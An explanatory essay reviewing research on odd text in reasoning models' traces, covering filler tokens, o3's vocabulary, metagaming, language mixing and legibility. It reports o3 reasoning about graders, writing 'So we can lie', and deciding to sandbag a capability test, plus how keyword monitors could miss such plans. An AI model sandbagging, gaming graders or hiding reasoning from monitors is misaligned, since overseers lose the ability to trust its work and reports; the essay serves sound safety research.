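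*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that a model can learn to use the dots. In one version of the paper's main task, the model sees a list of two-digit numbers and has to decide whether any three add up to zero, adding each column separately and keeping only the last digit. The numbers 10, 73 and 27 do, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. A list of 12 numbers contains 220 groups of three, which is a lot to check in one pass, but only 66 pairs. The model can use each dot to add up one pair and check for a third number that completes the sum. It then answers yes if it found one at any of the dots.

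A small model with 34 million parameters got every question right with dots but did poorly without them, even after five times as many training steps. It learned to use the dots only when its training included written solutions that used the same pair-by-pair method. Solutions in which each step depended on the one before didn't teach it to do so.

The theory behind the result also implies a limit on what dots can do. When a model writes "72" in its trace, the number goes back in at the network's first layer, and the next step can start from it. But a dot is the same input whatever the model worked out while writing it, so it can't pass a result back to the first layer. The model can compute at all the dots in parallel, but any chain of dependent steps has to fit within the network's fixed number of layers. Dots alone therefore aren't enough for a long calculation in which each line depends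 on the one before.

Newer models can use filler without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, put dots, counting sequences or the alphabet between a question and the space for its answer. They tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, neither of which had reinforcement learning for reasoning. The best results were:

| Task | Model | Accuracy without filler | Accuracy with filler |
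|---|---|---|---|
| Add a number to a recalled fact | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Add two recalled facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| Add two recalled facts | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| Find a letter in a recalled name | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| Find a letter in a recalled name | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| Solve a chain of equations | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |

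Filler placed before the question didn't help, which makes sense because the model can't process a question before receiving it. A third large model, Qwen 3 480B, improved slightly on the letter task but not on addition.

Brauer and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity on questions such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon (74 + 6). They could usually find both numbers in the activity at the dots, and the sum in the activity just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, they could still find the two numbers but not the sum.

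To test whether the model relied on this activity, the researchers took pairs of questions that differed only in the fact the model had to recall. They copied the activity at 100 dots from the first question into the second. When the model then answered the second question, the first question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the possible next tokens. In 13% of cases, the model gave the first question's answer outright. The model was therefore using what it had stored at the dots, even though they mean nothing to a reader.

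Accuracy on the first task was about ten points lower with scrambled filler, such as numbers out of order, than with regular filler. So the content of filler matters at least a little, and an irregular sequence seems to interfere. By that standard, a jumble of "disclaim" and "illusions" would be poor filler, while the regular blocks of dots in GPT-5's traces look more suitable.

The result closest to a reasoning model's normal behavior comes from Kimi K2.5, which did have reasoning training. With that reasoning switched off, filler raised its accuracy on the equations from 31% to 46%. When Brauer and colleagues showed it examples and told it not to reason in words, it wrote its own filler in 71% of attempts and benefited from that too. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that filler also greatly improved the most capable commercial models' answers to questions that require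 several facts in a row, and that repeating the question worked about as well. Brauer and colleagues cite a rise from 18% to 34% for Gemini 3 Pro on questions with three such steps.

In all these tests, the researchers supplied or asked for the filler and stopped the model from reasoning in words. The tests show that current models can do useful work while producing meaningless text. Brauer and colleagues leave open whether a model does this with odd words when it is free to write whatever it likes. A model that can write down an intermediate result such as "72" has less need to carry it silently across a row of dots.

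### Training on the wrong maze

Researchers at Arizona State University approached the question from the training side. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models with half a billion parameters, starting from scratch, to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example included a log from A\*, a standard search method, followed by the correct path. A\* always explores next the cell with the lowest value of

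*f* = *g* + *h*

where *g* is the number of steps taken to reach the cell and *h* is the distance still to go if there were no walls. The log lists the cells in the order A\* deals with them, along with both costs. Unlike a trace in English, it is either right or wrong, and a program can check which.

The researchers then trained other models on mazes paired with search logs from different mazes. These models found paths about as well as the models trained on the correct logs, and did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Further training with GRPO made the models more accurate without making their logs more valid. The length of a log also had little to do with how much work the maze required.

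Even the models trained on correct logs sometimes wrote an invalid log followed by a correct path, so a log that looks like the working behind an answer may not be. Models trained on correct logs still did much better than models trained on the paths alone, and the swapped logs worked about as well as the correct ones. Since even the wrong logs helped, the swapped logs are closer to filler than to vestigial text. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a related position paper, suggests that intermediate tokens may help because they give the model a consistent pattern to fit, whatever they mean.

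Nobody uses these models in practice, and their logs are readable text in a format the researchers chose, unlike strange text such as "marinade". The models learned to write the logs by imitation, with reinforcement learning added only afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show how a reasoning model comes to write gibberish or whether it relies on it. It does show that a model's reasoning text need not mean anything just because the model does better with it.

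Invalid traces may also do less harm in mazes than in other tasks. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, the similar experiment with school arithmetic, accuracy fell steeply on long calculations. The theory of filler tokens roughly predicts this, because long calculations have more steps that depend on earlier ones. Du and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary traces. Nearly every response to difficult competition problems contained at least one consequential step, while many responses to easy school problems contained none. The GPQA questions were hard for QwQ, so it probably needed some of what it wrote, though the part it needed could have been the readable text.

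## What do the odd words in OpenAI's models mean, and when did they appear?

Outsiders know more about o3's vocabulary than about that of any other OpenAI model, mainly because of a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research. OpenAI gave Apollo limited access to the traces of o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, according to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). The researchers were studying scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. They had to read the traces to look for it, and they devoted an appendix to the strange words they found there.

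### How common are the words?

The appendix compares the traces with general web text, using a word-frequency list from 2017, and looks for extreme outliers. The comparison is a ratio:

overuse = word's share of the traces ÷ word's share of web text

On science questions, o3 used "marinade" 8,344 times as often as people do on the web. For "overshadow", the figure reached about 60,000. If people write a word once in every 10 million words, the model would write it about once in every 1,200 words at the first rate and once in every 170 at the second.

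Only rare words can score this high. "The" makes up roughly one word in 20 of ordinary English, so a trace containing only that word would score just 20. The ratio works well for finding words like "marinade", but it doesn't show what they mean.

1a3orn had suspected that the excerpts in circulation were roughly the strangest one in 1,000. After another reader pointed to these counts, 1a3orn agreed that the odd words were very common, but remained wary of drawing conclusions from excerpts that somebody had selected.

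The ratio also doesn't show how the uses are spread out. One reader searched the traces from a sandbagging test, in which a model has a reason to do badly on purpose, and counted 114 uses of "marinade". Of these, 100 were in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade". Loops like this can greatly inflate a word's count, because the repeats aren't independent uses.

That matters for 1a3orn's comparison with the alignment tests, where o3 overused "marinade" about 17% less (6,943 times the normal rate). The gap is evidence against deliberate hiding, but a few long loops could account for it. The high rate on science questions is better evidence, because there is little to hide in a chemistry problem. o3 also wrote openly about being dishonest in one alignment test, where the trace includes "This indicates they can't check. So we can lie".

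### Words that changed their meaning

Other words changed in ways that are harder to notice than the odd words in loops. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) wanted to know when o3 started reasoning about how somebody would grade or monitor its work. They call this *metagaming*, a term from tabletop games for when players use knowledge that their characters don't have. They examined checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. These came from a stretch of reinforcement learning that aimed to make o3 more capable, before it had any safety training.

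Most of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's analysis uses five test scenarios. In one, the model keeps the logs at a treatment plant where some readings are over the limit, and the researchers check whether it falsifies them. They looked at how often the words "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" referred to something outside the story, such as the software that grades the model's attempt, rather than something inside it, such as an inspector who reads the logs. Early in training, the model rarely used these words. Later it used them more, and a larger share referred to grading or oversight outside the story.

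Longer reasoning doesn't explain the growth in metagaming. In the treatment-plant scenario, the share of traces with metagaming rose steadily while the traces stayed about the same length.

These meanings could plausibly have developed from the words' ordinary senses. A scoreboard displays a score, so the word could come to mean whatever decides the score. An aggregator combines results, which is also part of what a grader does. Someone who knows how these models are trained could learn the new senses from context, much as people pick up office slang. The words don't look like a way of saving tokens, since "grader" would do just as well, so they fit semantic drift better than compression.

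Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to find words like "scoreboard". "Marinade" stands out in a simple word count because people seldom write it and hardly any of the tasks call for it. "Scoreboard" is an ordinary word that fits its sentence, and in a scenario built around a repeated game it may refer to the game's actual scoreboard. Suppose it appears 100 times at an early checkpoint, always for the score of the game, and 100 times at a later one, 60 of them for the software that grades the model. The overuse ratio would be the same at both checkpoints, so the only way to find the change is to read the passages and work out what the word refers to in each.

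There may well be other words like this that nobody has spotted. An automatic monitor that searches for "grader" and "test" might also miss a plan to write whatever the aggregator will accept.

"Redwood" has changed in meaning more than any of these words. METR noticed that GPT-5 sometimes guessed correctly that it was being tested but attributed the test to the wrong organisation, such as Redwood Research. This may not have been a mistake, because Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that the model seemed to use "Redwood" for nearly anything related to AI safety or evaluation. In their five scenarios, the name was more common than "OpenAI", appearing up to 0.35 times per 1,000 reasoning tokens.

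The model uses "Redwood" as a general word, much as British people call any vacuum cleaner a hoover, but more loosely, with senses that include deception, alignment and testing. It also uses the name when it seems to be remembering similar tasks, which it may have made up. A reader who takes "Redwood" literally will think the model has a false belief about who is testing it, when the word shows only that the model suspects a test.

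"Autop" appears in phrases such as "OpenAI autop grader" and "autop-run", and its use also rose from almost nothing during capability training. One reader thought it named a particular OpenAI program and wondered how o3 could have heard of it. Schoen's best guess was that it came from "AutoPrompt", a method in a 2020 research paper, and that the model used it as a general term for testing software. The reader rechecked the transcripts and agreed that this meaning fitted. An informed outsider can evidently learn this vocabulary, though this one needed help from someone who had read a great many traces.

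### Does the model use what these words refer to?

A word with a recoverable meaning could still be useless to the model. The 2025 study provides some evidence on this. The model schemed more often when researchers edited its traces to remove reasoning about being evaluated, and less often when they added such reasoning. The idea that somebody is testing it therefore affects what the model does, and "watchers" and "Redwood" are among the words it uses to express that idea.

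The edits changed whole thoughts, so they don't show that the choice of word matters. The model might behave the same if "graders" replaced "watchers" throughout. If so, "watchers" would be readable jargon whose meaning affects the model's behavior, and a faithful paraphrase wouldn't change that behavior.

The results for the earlier version of o3 are less clear. In the discussion under *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a long excerpt comes from a sandbagging test given before safety training. The model has learned that it won't be deployed if it scores above 50%. It reasons that the real purpose must be to see whether it is cunning enough to fail deliberately. Then it worries that a low score wouldn't distinguish a cunning model from an incompetent one. The worry ends with this line:

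> But overshadow parted illusions: The typical model (ChatGPT) is high performance

The argument in the trace continues that a typical model would do well, so a low score would be a sign of cunning, and the model should therefore get answers wrong on purpose. The argument is strange, but a patient reader can follow it. The phrase "overshadow parted illusions" appears where a person might write "but wait", and removing it leaves every step of the argument in place.

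Even a reader who understood every word might not learn why the model acted as it did. When researchers altered this early version's reasoning, it wasn't clear whether the wish to look cunning had caused the sandbagging. The traces are so long, and double back so often, that they fit several incompatible explanations of the model's motives.

### Did safety training cause the repetition?

Schoen originally thought that o3's most degraded text came entirely from capability training. He changed his mind after seeing traces from earlier checkpoints. Those traces contained many odd words, including "Redwood" and "Myself", but runs such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" were far less common than in the released model. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reports the same pattern in traces from before alignment training.

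Between those checkpoints and the model's release, OpenAI gave o3 its safety training. Part of this shaped the traces directly, by training the model to imitate examples of reasoning about OpenAI's written rules. Schoen therefore suspects that safety training was largely responsible for the loops. This surprised him, because he had the impression from OpenAI's papers and statements that such training had little effect on legibility.

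If he is right, the odd words became common during capability training, and something later caused the models to repeat them in loops. That would make o3's worst passages poor evidence of what outcome-based reinforcement learning does by itself.

This could happen if the example traces already contained some odd words, because a model imitating them would preserve strange vocabulary as readily as plain English. It's less clear why imitation would increase the repetition. Another possibility is that the new habit of reasoning about rules clashed with older habits, as in 1a3orn's "conflicting shards". If so, the worst text should appear where the rules matter most. But "marinade" is at least as common on science questions as on alignment tests, which makes a clash over safety rules less convincing.

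The comparison can't prove that safety training on example traces was the cause, because OpenAI also made other changes to the model between the checkpoints and the release. To isolate the effect of the traces, OpenAI would need to train two copies of one checkpoint, identically except for the example traces, and count the loops in each. Schoen himself says the difference doesn't show that this kind of training has to affect legibility.

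The subject matter of the traces also changed. The share of traces with metagaming fell from 54.9% at the late checkpoint to 2.7% in the released model in the treatment-plant scenario, but rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in the sandbagging test. If loops are more likely with certain subjects, such changes could alter the number of loops even if the training had no direct effect on the model's style. The public evidence is also limited, mostly to a small number of released traces and Schoen's description of the others.

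nostalgebraist, who did the R1 rerun, accepts that the loops are rarer in the early traces but still finds those traces much harder to read than other companies'. The two disagree about whether drift of this kind is what reinforcement learning produces by default. But they agree that the long loops probably do nothing for the model.

### What happened in GPT-5 and its successors?

GPT-5 inherited some of o3's vocabulary. The excerpts METR published in 2025 include "marinade", "illusions" and "overshadow", and one line begins "Now we also must ensure marinade". They also contain the regular blocks of dots, which o3's published traces don't seem to have. In some places an apostrophe and a quotation mark appear where a word should be, as in "maintain optimizer ' "". Several words would fit the gaps. The model might have written these marks, or the export might have damaged the text.

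METR also studied traces from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later coding model, and readers spotted "marinade" and "illusions" in the excerpts. Two published traces from GPT-5.2 have none of the famous words, but two are too few to show that the words had disappeared. One reader thought the style of these traces still resembled o3's.

These models shouldn't each count as new evidence that reinforcement learning produces "marinade", because developers often train a new model on text from an old one. 1a3orn suspects that OpenAI saved time by starting the GPT-5 models on o3's traces, in which case they would have learned the vocabulary by imitation. The models may also share a base model. OpenAI hasn't confirmed either explanation. But people who have read many DeepSeek and Qwen traces report that those models don't use these words, and it's unlikely that several OpenAI models would develop the habit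 of using "marinade" independently.

OpenAI may have removed the strange traces before reusing them. But if nearly every o3 trace contained at least a few odd words, a strict filter would have left very little to train on, and a looser one would have let some of the words through.

For GPT-5.3-Codex, the published figure concerns foreign scripts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the system card for the model, gives Apollo's counts of reasoning tokens in non-Latin script:

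| Model | Share of reasoning tokens | Roughly one token in |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.016% | 6,300 |
| A version of GPT-5.2 | 0.012% | 8,300 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.55% | 180 |

The rate fell slightly and then rose about 46-fold. Such a sudden jump suggests a change in the training method or data, but the card doesn't identify one. The count leaves out odd uses of English and foreign words in the Latin alphabet, such as French or Vietnamese, so it wouldn't change if a model stopped writing "marinade" or used the word twice as often.

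Apollo's remarks on the foreign words give some support to two explanations. Some of the words sensibly replace an English word and are readable to anyone who knows the language, while others appear in loops and may be signs that the model is malfunctioning. The card doesn't report how many were of each kind, and nothing in it suggests that the foreign words hid anything. Apollo found low rates of covert behavior in GPT-5.3-Codex, comparable to GPT-5's, despite the much higher rate of foreign script. GPT-5.3-Codex dates from February 2026, so its figure is no guide to OpenAI's later models.

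### Which words mean something?

"Overshadow" is hard to classify because o3 uses it in several ways. In one trace it clearly means "override":

> This overshadows user instruction because developer-level instructions outrank user instructions.

Elsewhere the model uses it as a noun, as in "They may test overshadow", where the meaning is unclear. One reader of the transcripts argued that if "overshadow" were padding, the model wouldn't also write "overshadows" and fit it into a sentence. Another replied that the two forms may have no tokens in common, so a model could use one normally and the other as padding, even though people see them as the same word. "Illusions" and "marinade" never seem to change form to suit a sentence, which makes them better candidates for padding.

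There is a similar disagreement about "myself". Schoen thinks o3 often uses it for the part of itself that writes the trace, rather than the ChatGPT persona that answers the user. nostalgebraist considered this idea too but came to doubt it, because "I" or "we" could replace most uses. In one trace that OpenAI published with the metagaming post, "Myself (analysis channel) is internal" supports Schoen's distinction, but "Myself as ChatGPT", a little later, blurs it.

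Asking the models what the words mean hasn't helped much. When one user asked an OpenAI model about "marinade", it answered that "ensure marinade: X" means "make sure X is included". On further attempts, the model gave unrelated meanings, including "let this soak in", so it was probably guessing.

nostalgebraist gave o3 a string of its favourite words, including "marinade", "vantage" and "disclaim", and told it to think about them until it had worked them out. o3 treated the string as a puzzle. It counted letters, tried synonyms and shifted each letter along the alphabet. Partway through it fell into a loop and wrote the same 14-word phrase, made of those very words, 14 times. Then it added "(lol)" and went back to the puzzle, without connecting the loop to the phrase it was trying to explain.

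This is weak evidence against a stable private meaning. Schoen points out that o3 handles the user's text and its own reasoning as separate channels, and may not read a word in the user's text the way it uses that word in its reasoning. nostalgebraist answers that in this case both were in the same trace. Even so, as with the SPAR models, a model's failure to explain a word doesn't show that it has no use for the word.

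Where the words appear may be a better clue. In one trace on a chemistry question, o3 describes the shape of a molecule in recognizable terms, then writes "But vantage illusions parted", then "Ok overshadow", then "Let's compute". Here and in the sandbagging trace, the odd words come where the model abandons one line of thought and starts another. They might be cues that help it change direction, filler, or a verbal tic that goes with hesitation, but we can't tell which from their position.

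| Text | Most likely status | Main reason | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Watchers", "scoreboard", "aggregator", "autop" | Readable jargon | Readers can work out what the words refer to | The model might do as well with any synonym |
| "Redwood" | Readable but loose | Most uses concern testing, deception or AI safety | The exact sense is often unclear |
| Foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex | Often readable in translation | Many replace an English word sensibly | They are more common in loops |
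| Long runs of "disclaim", "illusions" or "marinade" | Probably vestigial | The runs add no visible information | They could act as filler or a context refresh |
| Single uses of "overshadow", "vantage", "parted" or "Myself" | Undetermined | Some have a plain sense and others have none | Nearby uses of the same word may differ |
| GPT-5's dots and missing words | Undetermined | They look like filler | The export may have altered the text |

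Schoen expects that deleting 50 repetitions of "marinade illusions" would make little difference to the model, but deleting "Redwood" or "Myself" wherever they appear would be a bad idea. nostalgebraist also thinks that removing all the odd words at once would probably hurt the model, since it has learned to work with them present. Some of that harm could come from the text being unlike what the model saw in training, so it wouldn't show that each word had a meaning.

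Because the odd words are sometimes meaningful and sometimes noise, it is risky to clean up traces with a list of banned words. Deleting every form of "overshadow" would remove a lot of noise, but it would also remove the verb from o3's conclusion that the developer's instructions override the user's.

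## Does keeping reasoning readable cost performance?

Developers can also train a model not to write strange text, and the effect on accuracy and trace length is a clue to what the text was for. If it saved tokens or held information that the model couldn't express as well in plain language, the model should become less accurate or need longer traces without it. If it was a useless habit, accuracy and trace length should barely change once the model has adapted.

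Reversing aimless drift should also have little effect on performance, even if the model uses the drifted words, since "grader" would work as well as "scoreboard". A performance loss near zero would therefore show that the strange text had no advantage over its replacement, but the model might still have been using it.

### DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language

*DeepSeek-R1* attributes R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese to its base model, which had learned from text in several languages. For R1, DeepSeek-AI discouraged mixing with a language-consistency reward:

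language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the trace

An English trace of 1,000 words with 50 in Chinese would score 0.95 instead of 1 for language. That 0.05 loss is small next to the 1 point for a correct answer. But if every attempt at a question is correct, their rewards may differ only in the language part, and GRPO then magnifies the difference, as it does with a small length penalty.

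DeepSeek-AI tested the reward's effect on a 7-billion-parameter model that it had first trained to imitate readable traces. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as reinforcement learning went on. The reward kept the language consistent, left accuracy on mathematics about the same and slightly lowered it on coding. The company used the reward anyway because people find consistent traces easier to read.

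This test covers one kind of strange text in one small model. The same reward would not discourage o3's "marinade", which is an English word and would raise the trace's score.

DeepSeek-AI did much more to make R1's reasoning readable. It sampled traces from R1-Zero and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more to match, and people checked the results. Later, the company removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, slightly above R1-Zero's 77.9%. The work on readability evidently didn't ruin the model, but R1 also had other training that R1-Zero lacked, which could have hidden a loss in performance.

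It's less clear how well the language reward worked on R1. On Chinese versions of 500 mathematics problems, *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* reports language switches in 27.1% of R1's answers but only 10.9% of R1-Zero's, the reverse of what you'd expect. The researchers suspect this happened because their settings made the software always pick the most likely token. But the share of tokens in the wrong language, which is closer to what the reward measures, was lower for R1 (0.38%, against 0.82%). R1 seems to have switched more often but for shorter stretches. The researchers also ran the DeepSeek models through OpenRouter, the service involved in the R1 hosting problem, so I wouldn't rely on either comparison.

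### Blocking a language without retraining

The main experiment in the same paper used QwQ-32B-preview, which the researchers could run themselves. They blocked every token from one language as the model wrote, but allowed mathematical notation. On the Chinese problems, blocking English lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points from about 90.6%, a net loss of 28 correct answers out of 500. A gap that large would rarely occur by chance (*p* = 0.0017).

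Some of QwQ's switches to English were useful. "Undefined" takes one token, while the two obvious Chinese equivalents take two each, and one of them can also mean "pointless". QwQ also tended to use English names for technical methods, such as "polynomial long division". These switches fit the compression explanation, and any bilingual mathematician could read them. Other switches look less useful. When QwQ was stuck, it sometimes changed to English altogether, but often still failed to solve the problem.

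Blocking English raised accuracy on a second set of problems, 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese college entrance examination. QwQ did better on these questions in Chinese (87.7%) than in English (84.3%), probably because it had seen many similar questions in Chinese, but it still switched to English. With so few questions, a three-point difference could easily be luck. Still, the result counts against a general benefit from mixing languages.

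The researchers also tested switches one at a time by blocking a natural switch or forcing an artificial one, then letting the model finish. On the examination questions, about 76% of 2,670 switches didn't affect whether the answer was right, 14% helped and 10% hurt. Changing any single token can alter the rest of a long calculation, so some of the helpful and harmful effects may be due to chance. The researchers then trained a small network to predict from QwQ's internal activity which switches would help. Letting this network control the switching raised accuracy by 1.6 points on the mathematics problems and 2.9 on the examination questions, but the results varied widely between test splits.

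*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, which covered 15 languages, reports that forcing models to reason in the Latin alphabet or in Chinese characters notably improved their accuracy. The two papers are compatible if models reason best in one or two languages. A restriction would then help if it kept the model in a strong language and hurt if it prevented the model from using one.

A mixture can also work better than either language alone. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) describes traces that a teacher model wrote mostly in English, keeping names, quotations and key terms in Korean. In most cases, this style led to better results than reasoning only in English or only in Korean, and Korean-only reasoning was clearly less accurate. The researchers designed the mixture, and anyone who knows both languages can read it. Requiring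 a single language can therefore reduce accuracy even if the model has no private language.

### Does mixing spread because it helps?

The University of Pennsylvania researchers behind the QwQ experiment argue that reinforcement learning encourages mixing because mixed answers are more often correct. They examined saved copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained with GRPO, on English mathematics problems:

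| Training step | Answers that mixed languages | Average score, mixed | Average score, one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 66% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 58% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 86% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | None left |

Mixed answers scored higher at first, so GRPO would have made mixing more likely whether or not it caused the higher scores. By step 1,200 the advantage had gone, but mixing still took over completely. If mixing were a better way to reason, you'd expect the advantage to last. This looks more like a habit that spread because it once accompanied good reasoning.

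The reversal could be chance, though. The percentages are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests that there may have been only 64 answers at each step. If so, only nine answers at step 1,200 kept to one language.

### Why a small cost is hard to interpret

Blocking English in QwQ lowered its score on the mathematics problems by several points, while DeepSeek's reward reduced its small model's performance very little. One difference is that QwQ had no chance to adapt. Some of its loss probably came from being pushed off-distribution, since blocking a stock phrase such as "Final Answer" can disrupt a model even if the phrase doesn't help it reason. The Pennsylvania researchers acknowledge that blocking tokens may itself hurt performance. But the two tests also used different models and problems, so adaptation may not fully explain the difference in results.

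A drop in performance that remains after training is also ambiguous. An extra reward changes what the model learns from each attempt, and some of the training that would have improved its coding may go towards its language instead. The drop may also be due to chance, since two equally good models that get about 90% of 500 problems right can easily differ by three percentage points.

1a3orn points out that the language reward also discourages ordinary human habits. If a model reproduced, word for word, the working of a bilingual student who takes notes in two languages, the reward would penalize it and accuracy might fall as a result, even though the model hadn't invented anything. A reward for complete sentences would have the same problem, because people also leave articles and verbs out of their notes.

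OpenAI found a clearer tradeoff between legibility and accuracy in its 2024 work on prover–verifier games, which predates its reasoning models. A large model wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and a smaller one judged whether they were correct. Training the large model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder for people to check when short on time. OpenAI then rewarded it for correct solutions that the small model accepted, and trained a "sneaky" version to write incorrect solutions that the small model would accept. The large model's solutions became easier to check, but it was less accurate than one trained only for correctness.

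Those solutions were written in ordinary language, so the drop in performance came from making the argument easy to verify rather than from giving up strange words. The 2026 comparison of 12 open models is less discouraging, because the more accurate models tended to be only slightly less useful to weaker readers. Reasoning models also write a separate answer for the user, so a developer can train only that answer to be clear. This avoids the drop in performance but lets the trace become harder to read.

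### Is drift the default?

If keeping traces readable barely hurts performance, most developers could do it, and most apparently do. People disagree about whether this takes deliberate effort. Bronson Schoen argues that outcome-based reinforcement learning produces semantic drift unless something counteracts it. He also expects some compression, because developers penalize length. He doesn't claim that models will invent a new language, or that they will all fall into loops like o3's.

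His best evidence comes from o3 before its safety training, when words such as "scoreboard" and "Redwood" were already changing meaning. R1-Zero also mixed languages, and gibberish spread during Meta's training of CWM, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to OpenAI. R1-Zero is especially relevant because DeepSeek-AI did very little to keep its traces readable.

Schoen thinks training made Claude's traces readable. He noticed that they lacked even mild compression, such as "linter complaining" for "the linter is complaining", which he would expect a length penalty to produce. Training could make traces readable directly, if a grader sees the trace and scores it along with the answer. It could also do so indirectly, because the same network writes both, and training it to write pleasant answers may change how it reasons.

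Anthropic has disclosed several cases of direct pressure on reasoning traces, all apparently accidental. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects them. In the largest, a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning traces to the reward function, according to Anthropic's alignment risk update for the model. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. The Opus 4.6 system card had already described a separate error, which exposed far fewer traces, mostly near the end of training. Traces from the older Opus 4 were also exposed after a miscommunication.

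Even 8% could matter. Suppose a grader takes 0.1 off the reward whenever it sees an odd word. Averaged over all attempts, that is only 0.008, but like a weak KL penalty, it could slowly remove a word that had spread by chance. The disclosures don't show that this happened, because the graders may not have penalized odd words at all. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* focuses more on the risk that a model trained this way may stop revealing in its trace that it intends to misbehave, so a readable trace could still be a poor guide to what the model will do.

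nostalgebraist and 1a3orn think that o3 is the outlier. nostalgebraist has read traces from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and several other families, and found all of them much closer to ordinary English than o3's. Some of these models are more capable than o3, and some probably had more reinforcement learning. If o3's style were the price of high performance, its competitors shouldn't have been able to beat it without paying.

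nostalgebraist's alternative is that the starting point matters most. A model that already writes readable traces when reinforcement learning begins will tend to keep doing so, because training builds on that style. Their main example is Claude. They report that Anthropic said it stopped deliberately rewarding or penalizing traces starting with Claude 4.5, but first trained the newer models to imitate traces from older ones. The newer models' traces seemed no less readable than those of their predecessors.

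The accidental exposures weaken that example, because Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview did get some direct pressure. nostalgebraist replies that showing some traces to a grader, without telling it what to do with them, may not do much for readability. OpenAI trained o3 on example traces, which sounds like stronger pressure, but its loops seem to have become worse. Schoen answers that training a model to imitate examples is different from grading its traces, so the result of one doesn't predict the result of the other.

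After nostalgebraist wrote that it would be surprising if Claude ever became as illegible as o3, Anthropic published the card-puzzle transcript from Mythos 5's training, which is some evidence for Schoen's view. The transcript is an extreme case, however.

Both sides can explain away cases that don't fit their view. nostalgebraist complains that Schoen counts an illegible model as support for his view but attributes a readable one to training pressure that outsiders can't see. Schoen similarly complains that the other side blames each illegible model on some mistake in its training. Most developers publish too little about their training for anyone to check these explanations. Google and xAI, for example, may have put a lot of pressure on their models' traces or none.

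R1 shows how much the dispute depends on definitions. Its training started from readable traces, as nostalgebraist and 1a3orn would recommend, but people had edited those traces for readability, which Schoen would call pressure. DeepSeek-AI also used the language reward and, for the last 400 steps, added a safety grader that read the trace as well as the answer. R1's readable traces are therefore weak evidence for either side.

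Two of the experiments above suggest that a readable start isn't enough if nothing afterwards protects it. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model began by imitating readable traces, but without the language reward it steadily mixed languages more. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in the table had also learned from R1's traces, and it ended up mixing languages in every answer. I find this better evidence than any comparison between companies, because outsiders know how these models started and what changed. But the models were small, and a sentence in two languages is much easier to read than a page of "vantage illusions parted". A readable start might still prevent the worse kinds of strange text.

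A clean comparison would train several copies of one large model with the same problems, length penalty and sampling settings. Half would start from readable traces and half from the base model's own. Within each half, some copies would be rewarded for both readability and correct answers, and the rest only for correct answers. The copies that start from readable traces and get no readability reward would be the most informative, because Schoen expects their traces to become less readable, while nostalgebraist and 1a3orn expect them to stay mostly readable. Each of the four setups would need several runs to distinguish a real loss in performance from chance.

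To measure how much readability itself lowers accuracy, the experimenters would also need a version with an equally strict but pointless rule, such as a penalty for semicolons. If that rule lowered accuracy as much as the readability reward did, the loss would come from disturbing the training. They should compare accuracy at the same trace length, because a model could keep its accuracy by writing longer traces. They would also have to check the training logs to confirm that no grader saw the traces in the runs without a readability reward.

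## Could the strange text be the start of a private code?

Strange text counts as a private code only if its words mean much the same thing each time, the model both writes and uses them, and informed outsiders cannot work out what they mean.

The model doesn't have to be perfectly consistent. In an invented example, a model starts with either algebra or geometry, equally often, and gets stuck. It writes "vantage" if algebra failed and "marinade" if geometry failed, but picks the matching word only with probability *p*. In bits, each word then carries

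information = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

With perfect consistency, this is one bit, enough to answer a yes-or-no question. At *p* = 0.9 it is 0.53 bits. At *p* = 0.5, the choice of word is unrelated to what failed, so it carries no information. The conflicting uses of o3's "overshadow" therefore don't rule out a code, but they make a precise one less likely.

A word can also carry information that the model never uses. If o3 wrote "illusions" more often on hard questions, a researcher could use the word to guess how hard a question was. But the word would be part of a code only if later steps in o3's reasoning depended on it.

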